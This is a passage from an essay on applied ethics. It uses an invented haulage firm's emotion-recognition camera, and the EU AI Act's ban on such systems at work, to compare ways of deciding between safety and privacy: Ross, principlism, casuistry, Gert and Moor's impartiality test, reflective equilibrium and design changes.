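
| What the system infers | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| A professional driver is tired and should take a break | Not an emotion, so outside the ban |
| An employee is angry with customers | Banned |
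| Staff in general are stressed, burnt out or depressed | Banned, even if the employer's reason is health |
| A worker is anxious or bored while using dangerous machines or chemicals | Allowed if this poses a specific danger, but not for judging performance |
| A customer phoning a call centre is angry | Outside this ban |

The firm uses the camera to look for anger and stress, so it has to rely on the safety exception. It can argue that a lorry on a motorway is a dangerous machine. The drivers can answer that vans, buses and taxis would then be dangerous machines too, and that an exception this wide would leave millions of workers without the ban's protection. The Commission wants a narrow reading of the exception, which favours the drivers, but "specific danger" could still cover an angry driver in a petrol tanker.

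Even if the exception applies, the firm has to show that the camera is strictly necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work. An alarm that only the driver hears or a more realistic timetable might be enough. The firm also must not use the data for anything else. That condition is difficult to keep, because a manager who learns that a driver was furious will probably remember it when she assigns work the next day.

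The boundary between fatigue and emotion is also uncertain. Stress is not among the Act's examples of emotions, and it has physical signs, such as a faster heartbeat. A supplier could therefore sell the same camera as an "alertness monitor". The Commission blocked one such relabelling by treating an "angry attitude" as an emotion, but it cannot foresee every name a supplier might choose.

Lawmakers have since amended the list of banned practices without changing this ban. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) added systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. Two months earlier, in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission had noted many suggestions to widen the ban on emotion recognition, for example to migration, but saw no immediate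 need to do so.

A further law may raise the same question. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on leaked drafts that would stop employers from using AI on workers' brain data to monitor their cognitive state. Under one draft, governments could permit the tracking of stress, focus and fatigue in high-risk settings. If lawmakers keep this wording, somebody will have to decide whether a lorry cab is a high-risk setting.

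### Describing what the firm does

Much of this legal argument is about descriptions. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised the general problem in 1958 as an objection to Kant. People can describe any action in many ways, and a different principle applies under each description. A person must therefore choose a description before applying Kant's test of whether she could want everyone to act on her principle. The manager can easily want every firm to "prevent crashes", but she would find it harder to want everyone with power over other people to "search their faces for anger". Both are accurate descriptions of what she is doing.

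Van den Hoven takes an example from computing. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had argued that it is sometimes permissible to copy a program for a friend. Another philosopher, Bernard Gert, thought people may disagree about this because one side describes the act too narrowly. Some call it "helping a friend" and others "illegally copying a software program". Gert described it as "violating a morally acceptable law to gain some benefit" and claimed that no impartial rational person would publicly allow such an act.

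Van den Hoven thinks the example shows that pluralists can still have good grounds for preferring one argument to another. He is right that "helping a friend" leaves out something important. But Gert's description also favours one side, and anyone who accepts it has already accepted most of his conclusion. By calling the law "morally acceptable", Gert assumes that lawmakers were right to forbid copying between friends, which is part of what people disagree about. He also leaves out that the friend benefits.

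The philosopher Onora O'Neill asked whether we should judge an act under the description the agent intends, one that stands out to other people, or one that nobody has noticed. All three matter for the camera. The manager intends to prevent crashes. The drivers see her as reading their moods. Perhaps nobody has noticed that she is also creating a record that lawyers may demand after a crash and use to blame a driver who did not cause it.

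The manager could keep adding facts until neither side can complain that she has left something out. She might write that the firm, to prevent crashes, films its drivers all day, infers their moods, sometimes wrongly, and reports them to the person who assigns their work. The drivers and the firm could both accept this description, but it falls under both "prevent deaths" and "do not spy on your staff", so she still has to decide which matters more.

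### Weighing safety against privacy

According to van den Hoven, many leading liberal philosophers since Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) have held that there are several values, which are incommensurable or at least conflict in practice. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Philosophers call two options incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

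Options can sometimes be compared even when the values involved are incommensurable. No unit measures both lives and privacy, but a camera that saved ten lives a year and recorded only sudden braking would clearly be better than one that saved nobody and filmed drivers while they slept.

Other comparisons are harder. Suppose the manager is choosing between the emotion camera and a slower timetable, which protects privacy but might prevent fewer crashes. After much thought, she cannot say that either plan is better. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to test whether such options are exactly equal. Suppose the camera's supplier now offers to delete recordings after 20 days instead of 21. If the plans had been exactly equal, this improvement would make the camera the better choice. But the manager is still undecided, so the plans were probably not equal.

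Many philosophers would conclude that the plans are incomparable. Ruth Chang argued in 2002 for another possibility, which she calls parity: two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal.

Chang's best-known argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly surpass Michelangelo, so they are not equal. Mozart is certainly more creative than a terrible sculptor, so those two are comparable. We can imagine a series of sculptors from the terrible one up to Michelangelo's level, each slightly better than the last. Chang thinks it implausible that one small improvement could make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart. If she is right, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, and the relation between them must be parity.

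The argument resembles a familiar puzzle in which losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but losing enough hairs does. The British philosopher John Broome had already suggested that in hard cases "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is. Chang replied that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by deciding how to use the word, but someone facing a hard choice would still have something to resolve after deciding how to use "better than". This seems right about the camera, because the drivers would not be satisfied if the manager told them she had adopted a more precise definition of "better".

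The manager might hesitate simply because she does not know how many crashes the camera would prevent, in which case a good study might end her doubts. The small-improvement test is convincing only if she is undecided about the values and not merely short of facts.

If the plans are exactly equal, the manager can toss a coin. If they are incomparable, her reasons cannot settle the choice. Chang has argued that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and thereby give herself a reason to choose it. This is an attractive account of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a musician, but it works less well for the manager, because her commitment to safety gives 300 other people no reason to accept a camera.

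### Consistency between decision-makers

Suppose the firm lets each depot decide. The manager in Lille installs the cameras and the manager in Ghent refuses them, although both have consulted their drivers and considered the same values. If the options are on a par, neither has made a mistake. They have also met van den Hoven's requirement that cases which differ morally must differ in some other way, because both choices were permissible in both places. Still, if a driver in Lille asks why the firm films him and not a colleague who drives the same routes, the firm can only answer that he has a different manager.

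European regulators face a version of this problem. The European Commission wrote its guidelines so that authorities would apply the bans uniformly, but it also wrote that each case needs its own assessment and that its examples are only indicative. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, repeats this in *Prohibited practices*. Member states may also protect workers more strictly, for instance by forbidding emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

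Differences between inspectors are more troubling than differences between countries' laws. A driver who crosses a border can accept that another country has stricter laws, because its citizens chose their lawmakers and can replace them. He has no such reason to accept it when two inspectors in the same country disagree about whether his lorry is a dangerous machine, because nobody chose that difference.

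People who share a single aim can still disagree. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to set premiums for the same customers. The underwriters all aimed to set a profitable price, but any two of them typically differed by 55% of their average quote. Executives had expected about 10%. Pluralism cannot explain this kind of difference, though it adds another source of disagreement.

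### Predictability

People bound by a decision also want to know in advance what it will be. EU law, for example, requires lorry drivers to take a break of at least 45 minutes after four and a half hours at the wheel. The rule is crude, because it makes alert drivers stop but doesn't require a break for a driver who is exhausted after three hours. But drivers can plan their routes around it, and a manager cannot reinterpret it when a delivery is late.

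A driver watched by the camera doesn't know which expression will set off an alert or what the manager will do about it. He may learn only that a blank face is safer. Suppliers have a similar problem because they must invest in a product before they know whether a regulator will accept it as a safety device.

Past decisions could help with ambiguous cases, but there are very few. In its May 2026 review, the European Commission reported that the rules for enforcing the bans would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that countries were still designating the authorities to enforce them. Most member states saw no need to change the list of bans, partly because they lacked practical experience with it.

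Deciding each case on its merits makes people unpredictable whatever moral theory they hold. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that people who always chose the act with the best consequences would find it hard to rely on each other's promises. Such a person has reason to keep a promise mainly because others expect her to, but they have reason to expect this only if they think she has reason to keep it. Mill's secondary principles and Hare's intuitive level of thinking are partly responses to such difficulties.

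### Accountability and bias

An inspector can read the instrument that records a driver's driving time to check whether he took his 45-minute break. A manager's judgement is much harder to check, because she can say that she considered safety and privacy and found safety more important, and the inspector has no scale to show that she weighed them badly.

The manager also has interests of her own. Her firm pays for a damaged lorry and higher insurance premiums, but she does not have to work in front of the camera. Without a fixed weight for safety, she can treat it as overriding when the burden falls on the drivers and as one factor among many when it falls on the firm. An inspector could at least ask why a firm that appeals to safety keeps a timetable that makes its drivers angry.

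The software adds its own bias. The European Commission quotes the Act's warning that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that emotion-recognition systems have limited reliability and can lead to discrimination. Even a fairly accurate system can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that drivers are dangerously angry in 100 out of 10,000 shifts. The software detects 80 of these, but it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 9,900 shifts, or 495 times. The manager receives 575 alerts, and only about one in seven is correct.

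Suppose the false-alarm rate is 10% for drivers from a region where people talk loudly and frown when they concentrate. A calm driver from that region is twice as likely as a calm colleague from elsewhere to get a call from the manager. If the manager uses her judgement about which alerts to believe, she may correct the error, but she may equally believe the alerts about drivers she already dislikes.

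The Commission suggests that an employer obtain a written expert opinion, with reasons, before using such a system. This makes it harder to invent reasons afterwards. The opinion can still be bad, though, and the expert bears none of the consequences if it is.

Van den Hoven reports a related complaint by the American judge Richard Posner, who thought that academic moralists face no outside checks and therefore have no incentive to be useful. Van den Hoven considers this criticism coarse but not unfounded. It applies at least as much to a consultant who recommends the camera on utilitarian grounds as to a pluralist who relies on judgement.

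General rules do not remove bias either. The people who write them have often heard from the industries they affect, and inspectors decide whom to visit. But a biased rule is public, so the people it harms can see it and object.

### Does good judgement need principles?

Despite these difficulties, some philosophers think the manager may not need a general rule to decide well. Nagel thought that people may resolve particular conflicts without being able to state a principle that explains the solution, and he compared ethics with belief. People don't expect a single theory of how to decide what to believe about physics, history and their neighbours, but they still form reasonable beliefs about all of them.

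Nagel thought people should take explicit reasoning as far as it goes and then judge, rather than follow their feelings. He warned against giving up on rational decision because it leaves some questions unresolved, and against ignoring every consideration that does not fit a system. A manager who values only what she can count in accident statistics makes the second mistake.

The comparison with belief is helpful up to a point. A doctor may recognise an illness before she can explain how, and we trust her because later tests usually confirm her diagnoses. The manager's decision to put privacy before safety can't be checked in this way. Nagel may well be correct that good judgement can go beyond principles, but the drivers cannot tell from this whether their manager has good judgement.

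The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy went further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), defending particularism, the view that moral thinking does not depend on general principles. His main argument is that a consideration can be a reason for an action in one case and a reason against it in another. He thinks this is true of reasons in general. If something looks red to me, I normally have a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

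Dancy's moral examples work the same way. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but if I discover that you stole it from the library, I may have no such reason. In the cab, the fact that an alert would reveal something about a driver's private state to the manager may be a reason to send it if the driver is having a heart attack, and a reason to suppress it if he is crying about his divorce.

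Generalists, who believe that moral thinking depends on principles, can explain the cab case without claiming that any reason changes direction. They can say that revealing a driver's private state always counts against an alert, but that saving his life outweighs the intrusion. The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross held a view of this kind in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, and thought that each always counts in the same direction, although no rule fixes which prevails when they conflict. Ross was therefore both a pluralist and a generalist, so pluralists do not have to accept Dancy's particularism.

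The stolen book is harder for Ross to explain, because it is strange to say that I still have some reason to return it to the thief. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), answered that a principle can include its own exceptions. "Return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it" is still a principle. Dancy can reply that the list of exceptions may never end. McKeever and Ridge proposed default principles, which state that a feature is a reason unless some other feature of the situation explains why it is not. Default principles preserve generalism but give less guidance. If the Lille depot adopted the principle "do not reveal drivers' feelings unless something in the situation defeats this reason", its drivers would still want to know what defeats it.

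Generalists also defend principles because people need to trust each other. Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, asked readers in 2000 to imagine making a deal with someone they knew only to be a particularist. Since she does not believe that having made a promise is always a reason to keep it, they could not be confident that she would do her part. McKeever and Ridge likewise think that accepting principles makes people more predictable and protects them against special pleading, the habit of making exceptions when it suits oneself.

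Suppose the manager promises that alerts will never affect pay. Hooker's argument explains why the drivers would be uneasy if she added that promises sometimes count for nothing. But a follower of Ross offers them only a little more reassurance, since he thinks a promise always has some weight but can be outweighed. Particularists can add that people trust colleagues for their character and past conduct, and seldom ask about their theory of reasons.

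Hooker's argument is also about which habits of thought are useful, and Dancy could be right about reasons even if people could rely on each other less when everyone believed him. But usefulness matters a great deal to an institution. A firm that deals with 300 people who have little reason to trust its judgement should publish some fixed commitments, whichever theory of reasons is true.

### The camera under a single theory

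A utilitarian manager would ask only whether the camera increases well-being. Suppose she estimates that a serious crash reduces well-being by 1,000 units and that filming reduces it by 1 unit a year for each of the 300 drivers, or 300 units a year in total. She should install the camera if it prevents one serious crash every two years, which avoids a loss of 500 units a year, but not if it prevents one every five years, which avoids a loss of only 200. The gains and losses are equal at about one crash prevented every three years and four months.

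A single firm has too few serious crashes for anyone to tell from them which estimate is right. If the number falls from two to one in the year after installation, the cause may be the camera or a mild winter. As with the violent games, two utilitarians could reach opposite conclusions, and neither could prove the other wrong until years later.

They could also disagree about how to describe the act. One may think she is installing 300 cameras, while the other may think she is helping to make such cameras normal throughout the industry and so count the unease of every driver in Europe. A Kantian faces this problem too, since Anscombe first raised it as an objection to Kant. They may also disagree about whether to count a driver's objection if he soon stops noticing the camera. A utilitarian who measures pleasure might ignore it, but one who counts preferences would not.

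The difficulty most distinctive of pluralism is deciding how much weight to give each value. Two pluralists could know everything about the camera's effects and still disagree about how much loss of privacy saving a life would justify, whereas the two utilitarians would have to agree if they knew all the consequences and measured well-being in the same way. But utilitarians may not escape the difficulty entirely. Chang's example concerns a single value, creativity, that has several aspects. If well-being also has several aspects, such as pleasure and a sense of control over one's life, a utilitarian may find that two options are on a par.

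## What can take the place of a general rule?

The haulage manager still has to decide about the cameras. Suppose her lorries carry petrol and her lawyers believe the safety exception in the AI Act covers the cameras, so the law leaves the choice to her. She could install the cameras as planned, fit a device that warns only the driver, or give the drivers more time for their deliveries.

Philosophers have worked out several ways to decide without a general rule. A good method would also make her decision easier for the drivers to predict and check, and harder for her to bias in her own favor.

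### Weighing duties case by case

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, would have an analyst begin by listing the duties that bear on the case. He called these prima facie duties, meaning duties a person has to carry out unless another morally important feature of the situation outweighs them. Ross apologised for the phrase because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, and he meant something real. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to prevent a serious accident does the right thing, but the promise still counts. Ross thought he should feel some compunction and make it up to the friend.

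Ross listed seven kinds of duty without claiming that the list was complete. The details of the case in the table are invented.

| Duty | Where it arises in the case |
|---|---|
| Keeping promises | The drivers' contracts promise them privacy while they rest in the cab |
| Repairing wrongs one has done | The firm will owe something to any driver who loses work through a false alert |
| Returning services | The drivers worked unpaid overtime when the firm nearly failed |
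| Justice, or happiness in proportion to merit | The software more often misreads careful drivers from one region |
| Doing good to others | A call from the manager might help a driver in distress |
| Improving oneself | Little bearing here |
| Not injuring others | A tanker crash can kill, and constant filming may make drivers ill |

The manager then studies the situation until she forms an opinion about which duty matters most. Ross believed the general principles are as certain as the axioms of geometry, but a decision about a particular case is a "considered opinion (it is never more)". He compared such a decision to judging a poem, where a reader can point to good and bad lines but cannot deduce from them how beautiful the whole poem is.

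Ross did offer some guidance about weight. Promises, repairs and the return of services usually count for a great deal, and the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. He also thought people should not break a promise for a tiny gain, such as when keeping it would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. The manager should therefore not break the drivers' contracts to save a little on insurance. She might break them if doing so would prevent a fatal fire every year, but Ross did not specify how large the benefit must be in the cases in between.

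Because the duty not to harm is stricter, it also matters whether the manager is helping to cause the danger. If she thinks of the cameras as protecting motorists from angry drivers, she is doing good, and her promise may come first. But if her timetable makes the drivers angry, she is endangering the motorists herself, which is a strong reason to change the timetable before she breaks her promise to the drivers.

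Critics of Ross usually object to how he weighs duties against each other. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, quotes the philosopher Henry Richardson, who criticised intuitive balancing for its "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding". Ross had answered a similar objection by saying that a utilitarian who values both knowledge and pleasure also has only an opinion about which is the greater good. This is a fair reply to such a utilitarian, but it does not help a driver who wants to know why his manager gave his privacy so little weight.

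Ross's list makes it harder for a manager to describe a case in a way that suits her, because she has to look for promises and past wrongs that she might prefer to forget. An inspector can check whether she considered them. But managers at two depots could still weigh the same duties differently. The list also gives little protection against bias. Ross treated the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, and directors who fit that description may all believe that drivers should not mind a camera.

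### Making principles specific

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress gave doctors a more definite guide in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Its four principles are respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. They are mid-level principles, more specific than a theory such as utilitarianism and more general than a decision about one patient. Like Ross's duties, they allow exceptions. People who disagree about moral theory can accept them. David Wright used them in his ethical impact assessment of technology.

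The manager could sort the arguments under the four principles, but this would only organise the ones she already knows. Autonomy would favour the drivers, beneficence the motorists, and nonmaleficence both.

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert made this objection in 1990. They called the principles mere chapter headings and coined the word "principlism" as a criticism. Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, explains their reasoning. The principle of utility sums up a whole theory, so a utilitarian who is unsure how to apply it can consult that theory. Beauchamp and Childress took autonomy from Kant, beneficence from Mill and justice from Rawls, but left the theories behind. People therefore have no underlying theory to consult when two of the principles conflict, and Clouser and Gert concluded that the principles help only in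 cases where people don't need guidance.

Clouser and Gert also objected that one heading can cover two kinds of demand. "Respect autonomy" may mean the firm must not deceive its drivers, which it can obey all the time and towards everyone. It may also mean the firm should help drivers gain control over their working lives, which has no natural limit. They counted only the ban on deception as a moral rule and regarded the help as an ideal, which morality encourages but does not require.

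Beauchamp and Childress answered that morality does require people to help others in some cases, and pointed out that Gert himself accepted a duty to help a child who collapses in one's arms. Annoni adds that professionals have duties to help that other people lack, and suggests combining these duties with Gert's general rules. The manager's role carries such a duty. She must tell the drivers what the cameras record, because they cannot object to what they do not know about. The objection is therefore weaker in a workplace than between strangers.

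Beauchamp and Childress conceded that their principles are little more than a classification scheme until people add content. In *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, Beauchamp (2003) thought that model cases, facts and organisational experience may all be needed to supplement the principles. He and Childress added content mainly through specification, a method they took from Richardson.

To specify a principle, someone adds clauses about what people may do, when, how and to whom. The clauses have to be relevant, and whatever satisfies the narrower principle must also satisfy the original. Furlan gives the example of narrowing respect for autonomy to a duty to follow the instructions that a patient wrote before she became incompetent. The manager might specify two principles like this:

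- "Respect drivers' privacy" becomes "do not record a driver's face or voice while he is off duty, and do not tell the person who assigns his work how he feels".
- "Protect other road users" becomes "warn a driver at once if his lorry drifts out of its lane while carrying petrol".

The general principles seemed to conflict, but the firm can follow both of the narrower ones. Every depot can apply them the same way, drivers know what to expect, and an inspector can search for off-duty recordings. Specification makes decisions more consistent and predictable than Ross's weighing does.

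But the conflict disappeared because of the clauses the manager chose. A director might narrow privacy to "do not show recordings to anyone outside the firm", which would allow the original plan. Clouser and Gert objected that specification includes no impartial way to choose between such versions. Furlan argues that people must decide which principle should give way before they can specify either. He also doubts that anyone can improve a principle while keeping its whole content. If privacy requires only that the cameras stop when a driver goes off duty, a firm that films him for nine hours a day respects his privacy, which many drivers would deny.

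Even agreed rules need interpretation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that rules have an "open texture", because language leaves some doubt about which cases they cover. For example, a driver who lies in his bunk for three hours waiting for a loading bay may consider himself off duty even though the payroll lists him as on duty. Furlan sides with the particularist and doubts that anyone could list every exception. The manager only needs rules that work on most days and some other way to decide the remaining cases.

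It matters more who writes the rules. Annoni points out that doctors drafted and approved the World Medical Association's code of ethics for doctors, and that such a code may protect the interests of the people who wrote it while sounding neutral. A firm's managers could likewise write neutral-sounding rules for its drivers that protect the managers' interests. Richardson's later work, discussed in Cruft's *Moral powers and the moral community* (2023), suggests a partial remedy. Two people first work out together what an unclear right requires of them. Others then come to accept their solution, and finally the moral community as a whole ratifies it. A driver and a manager could begin to define privacy in a cab this way, provided that the driver can refuse a proposal without losing his next job.

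### Comparing settled cases

Casuists start from cases that people have already settled. Today "casuistry" usually means clever excuse-making, partly because Blaise Pascal ridiculed Jesuit casuists in the 1650s. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s and noticed that its members often agreed about particular cases but not about the principles behind their verdicts.

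In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, Jonsen divided casuistry into morphology, taxonomy and kinetics. Morphology means identifying the structure that a case shares with others of its kind. With workplace monitoring, this includes who watches whom, why, and what the watchers can do with the results. Taxonomy means placing the case in a series with a paradigm, a case whose verdict hardly anyone disputes. Kinetics concerns how a verdict on one case affects verdicts on others.

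The manager could compare her plan with four cases.

| Case | Usual verdict | Similarity to her plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device records a lorry driver's hours at the wheel | Acceptable | An employer monitors drivers for safety | It records times, not moods |
| A landlord hides a camera in a tenant's bedroom | Wrong | It films a place where someone sleeps | The drivers would know, and the purpose is safety |
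| An airline records pilots' voices in the cockpit | Acceptable | It records people doing dangerous work | Investigators normally listen only after an accident or a serious incident |
| A breath-testing lock stops a drunk driver from starting a lorry | Usually acceptable | It checks whether he is fit to drive | It measures alcohol much more reliably than software reads moods |

At night, the plan is too much like the bedroom camera. By day, the cockpit recorder is the most useful comparison, because airlines accept recording but limit who may listen and when. The manager could therefore keep the recordings locked in the lorry and let investigators open them after a crash. She would give up live alerts, which have no counterpart in the cockpit and from which the person who assigns the work would learn how each driver feels.

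If the firm publishes its decisions and reasons, the drivers can predict how it will treat similar cases, much as lawyers predict rulings from earlier judgments. The manager in Ghent would have to explain why her drivers' situation differs from the one in Lille. Casuistry can therefore make decisions more consistent without requiring anyone to agree on a moral theory.

The result depends heavily on which cases the manager compares. A director who starts from the breath-testing lock may conclude that the firm can check anything that makes a driver unfit. The manager would have to reply that reliability and the use of the information matter more, which is close to stating a principle. *Theory and Bioethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts casuistry near the particularist end of a range of methods and Beauchamp and Childress's mid-level principles at the other end. In practice,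 the two approaches are closer than this suggests. Furlan reports that Jonsen thought specification and casuistry need each other.

Emerging technologies are difficult for casuists because few cases about them are settled. No older device guessed the feelings of 300 people all day, so every comparison leaves something out. A settled verdict can also be wrong. Many employers once thought it obvious that they could dismiss a woman for getting married. A series of small steps can also end in something few people would have approved at the start. If the firm accepts cameras in petrol tankers, they become a precedent for cameras in buses, and then perhaps in schools.

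### Excluding unjust policies first

In *Just consequentialism and computing*, Moor (1999) proposed that people first exclude unjust policies and then choose among the rest by their consequences. To identify the unjust ones, he adapted a test from Gert. A person describes a policy in general terms and asks what would happen if everyone knew about it and could follow it. She has to judge without knowing whether she would gain or lose. Moor's example is a company that secretly sells products with defective computer chips. No rational person would allow this, because everyone would then be at risk from other sellers who did the same. But he thought people could accept a home's electronic alarm that reports intruders to the police, because it harms only those who have already harmed someone else.

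Gert called this impartiality the blindfold of justice. It resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. But people wearing Gert's blindfold may weigh the same benefits and harms differently. They will all agree that some policies are unjust and others just, and will disagree about the rest.

The manager can sort her options accordingly. No impartial person would allow firms to hide cameras in cabs. Everyone would probably also reject filming drivers while they sleep, since it does nothing for safety when the lorry is parked. Nobody is likely to call it unjust to give drivers more time, or to fit a device that only the driver can hear. Impartial people would still disagree about sending live alerts to the manager with the drivers' full knowledge, because one might fear a tanker fire more than being watched at work, and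 another might not.

She can then compare the likely effects of the warning device and the new timetable, and choose one or both. Under Moor's approach, she does not have to find the best possible policy. He compared policy makers to sailors, who must keep away from the reef but can reasonably prefer different courses in open water and often have to correct the one they choose.

The test makes it harder for the manager to favour herself, because she has to ask whether she would let the firm's owners film her face at work and look at the results before deciding her bonus. She also cannot justify a bad policy by its large benefits alone. In 1990, the software company Lotus planned to sell a database with the names, incomes and buying habits of 120 million Americans, but dropped the plan after a public outcry. Moor argued that even if the sale did no long-term harm, allowing it would mean letting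 anyone take similar risks with people's data whenever the benefits seemed substantial.

Moor was less clear about disputed policies, which matter most in an ambiguous case. He wrote that a policy should not be one that every impartial person would regard as unjust, and live alerts meet this condition. But he also wrote that people should select from the policies that are just, which may exclude live alerts. If disputed policies are eligible, the manager has to compare their consequences, and she again needs a way to weigh crashes against privacy. If they are not, one reasonable objector could block a measure that would save many lives. According to Annoni, Gert thought people may act on a disputed policy but could still be liable to punishment for it. That does not settle whether the manager should install the cameras.

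Gert's test, like Kant's, gives different results depending on how someone describes the policy. Gert allowed descriptions to include only morally relevant features that everyone can understand, but people disagree about which features are relevant. Gert's and Moor's arguments against copying software for a friend both assume that copyright law is just.

### Wide reflective equilibrium

Ross's duties, the four principles, the settled cases and Gert's test all give the manager something fixed to rely on. In wide reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls and Norman Daniels developed, she may revise anything. She compares her judgements about cases, her principles and her background theories, including scientific ones, and changes whatever seems least secure until they all fit together. Van den Hoven describes the method as a sketch of how sensible people proceed, not a decision procedure.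 He values it as a middle way between deducing every answer from principles and doing without principles.

The manager might reason as follows:

1. She starts from the principle that an employer may monitor anything that affects road safety.
2. She realises that a quarrel with his wife can affect a driver's safety, so the principle would let the firm listen to his calls home. She is certain that this would be wrong.
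3. She narrows the principle and decides that an employer may monitor how someone drives, but not his private reasons for driving badly.
4. She notices that she approves of a device that wakes a driver when his eyes close, although it monitors his body. She now concludes that an employer may warn a driver who is becoming unfit to drive, without collecting information about the cause.
5. She takes account of how often the software misreads faces, and stops treating anger as something a camera can detect as easily as closed eyes.

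She ends up with a device that warns tired drivers and a rule against inferring or reporting their feelings. Unlike specification, this process can change her general principle as well as the clauses she adds to it.

Van den Hoven thinks that there are few constraints on moral thinking, and lists four. A person has to:

- explain why she holds some moral beliefs and not others
- do everything she can to free her actions from ignorance, error and possible bias
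- remove inconsistencies from her moral beliefs
- judge two cases differently only if they also differ in some other relevant respect.

Under the last constraint, if the manager puts cameras in every tanker except the one that the owner's nephew drives, she has to name a relevant difference or treat him like the others. She can leave out the office staff because they do not transport petrol. To meet the constraint on bias, she should test the software on drivers from different regions before relying on it. Because she has to explain her beliefs, the drivers can dispute them. The four constraints make a manager more accountable and consistent, but the managers in Lille and Ghent could both have met them all.

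Critics object that the process may only make people's prejudices consistent. Suppose the directors believe that lorry drivers are hot-tempered and office workers are not. They put cameras only in the lorries, get hundreds of alerts about angry drivers and none about office workers, and conclude that they were right. Their beliefs are consistent, and they can name a difference between the groups. Annoni makes a similar criticism of medical ethics, arguing that if most of the people reflecting are already inside the system, they may entrench their bias instead of correcting it. Furlan adds that a utilitarian or Kantian principle could also meet Beauchamp's conditions for a considered judgement, so those conditions give no reason to prefer his four principles.

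One reply is that the directors have not done the job properly. They learned nothing about office workers because they never filmed any. Anyone who knows a little about statistics can tell them this, and van den Hoven's constraint on error obliges them to listen. This reply works if somebody notices the mistake. Another reply is that nobody has a better starting point. Ross thought that people can correct moral convictions only by comparing them with other convictions, much as scientists correct one observation by comparing it with others. Monists also rely on convictions when they ask people to reject a theory because its results are unacceptable.

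The objection is most convincing when all the participants stand to gain from the same conclusion. The manager should therefore include the judgements of drivers and of people who live along the route before she settles on her own view. Even then, the group might share a prejudice against people who are absent.

### Changing the design

Philosophers often treat a dilemma as given and ask for the best response. In the trolley problem, which van den Hoven uses as an example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. Engineers often reply that the railway is badly designed. Van den Hoven admits that this doesn't properly answer the philosopher's question, but thinks it is the right response to many real dilemmas, because they result from hundreds of earlier design decisions. Following the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, he argues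 that people have a higher-order duty to prevent situations in which they cannot meet all their obligations.

The haulage firm's dilemma also arose from earlier choices. Someone chose to point the camera at the driver rather than the road, to have the software look for anger rather than late braking, and to send the alert to the person who assigns the work. Someone else set delivery times that make drivers angry. If only the driver hears the warning, he can slow down without his manager learning anything about his feelings. If he has an extra hour, he has less reason to speed.

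Keulartz, Schermer and colleagues (2004), in *Ethics in Technological Culture*, discuss speed limiters as devices that take over a responsibility from their users. A limiter keeps a lorry below a set speed whatever the driver's mood, and it works the same way at every depot. But such devices also redistribute control. Keulartz and colleagues compare the contraceptive pill, which a woman can stop taking when she likes, with an implant that a health professional inserts and that works for up to five years. A designer who ends a conflict by taking a decision away from the user should count the user's loss of control as a drawback.

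Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, holds that values conflict in a design choice when they favour different options and none always takes priority. In a 2015 chapter, he compared several ways of dealing with such conflicts, using the example of the search for a refrigerator coolant that would not damage the ozone layer. Some alternatives burned easily and others stayed in the atmosphere for a long time, so safety and environmental protection favoured different substances.

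Designers can put a price on each value or trade one value directly against another, but both methods require them to know how much of one value is worth a given amount of another. They can instead set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum. The manager might require a device that detects nine out of ten dangerous lane changes and sends no images out of the cab. She would no longer need to decide how much privacy a gain in safety is worth, but she would have to justify choosing nine out of ten. If no product met both requirements, she would have to relax one, and to do that she would have to weigh safety against privacy again.

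Van de Poel also recommends looking for innovations that reduce the conflict. One example is the storm surge barrier in the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary that the Dutch government planned to close with a dam after the flood of 1953. Fishermen and environmentalists objected that a dam would destroy the tidal habitat. Engineers instead built a barrier, completed in 1986, with gates that close only when a storm threatens. It protects the people and most of the habitat, but it cost much more than a dam and weakened the tides.

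Value sensitive design, a method that dates from the 1990s, helps designers find out which values a product affects by combining conceptual analysis, research on users and technical work throughout development. Manders-Huits and Sollie consider it useful but incomplete, because designers cannot infer what is right from what the public values. If most drivers said they did not mind the software misreading their foreign colleagues, designers could record this opinion but would need an ethical theory to criticise it. Designers who redesign a product therefore still need the other methods to decide which values to protect.

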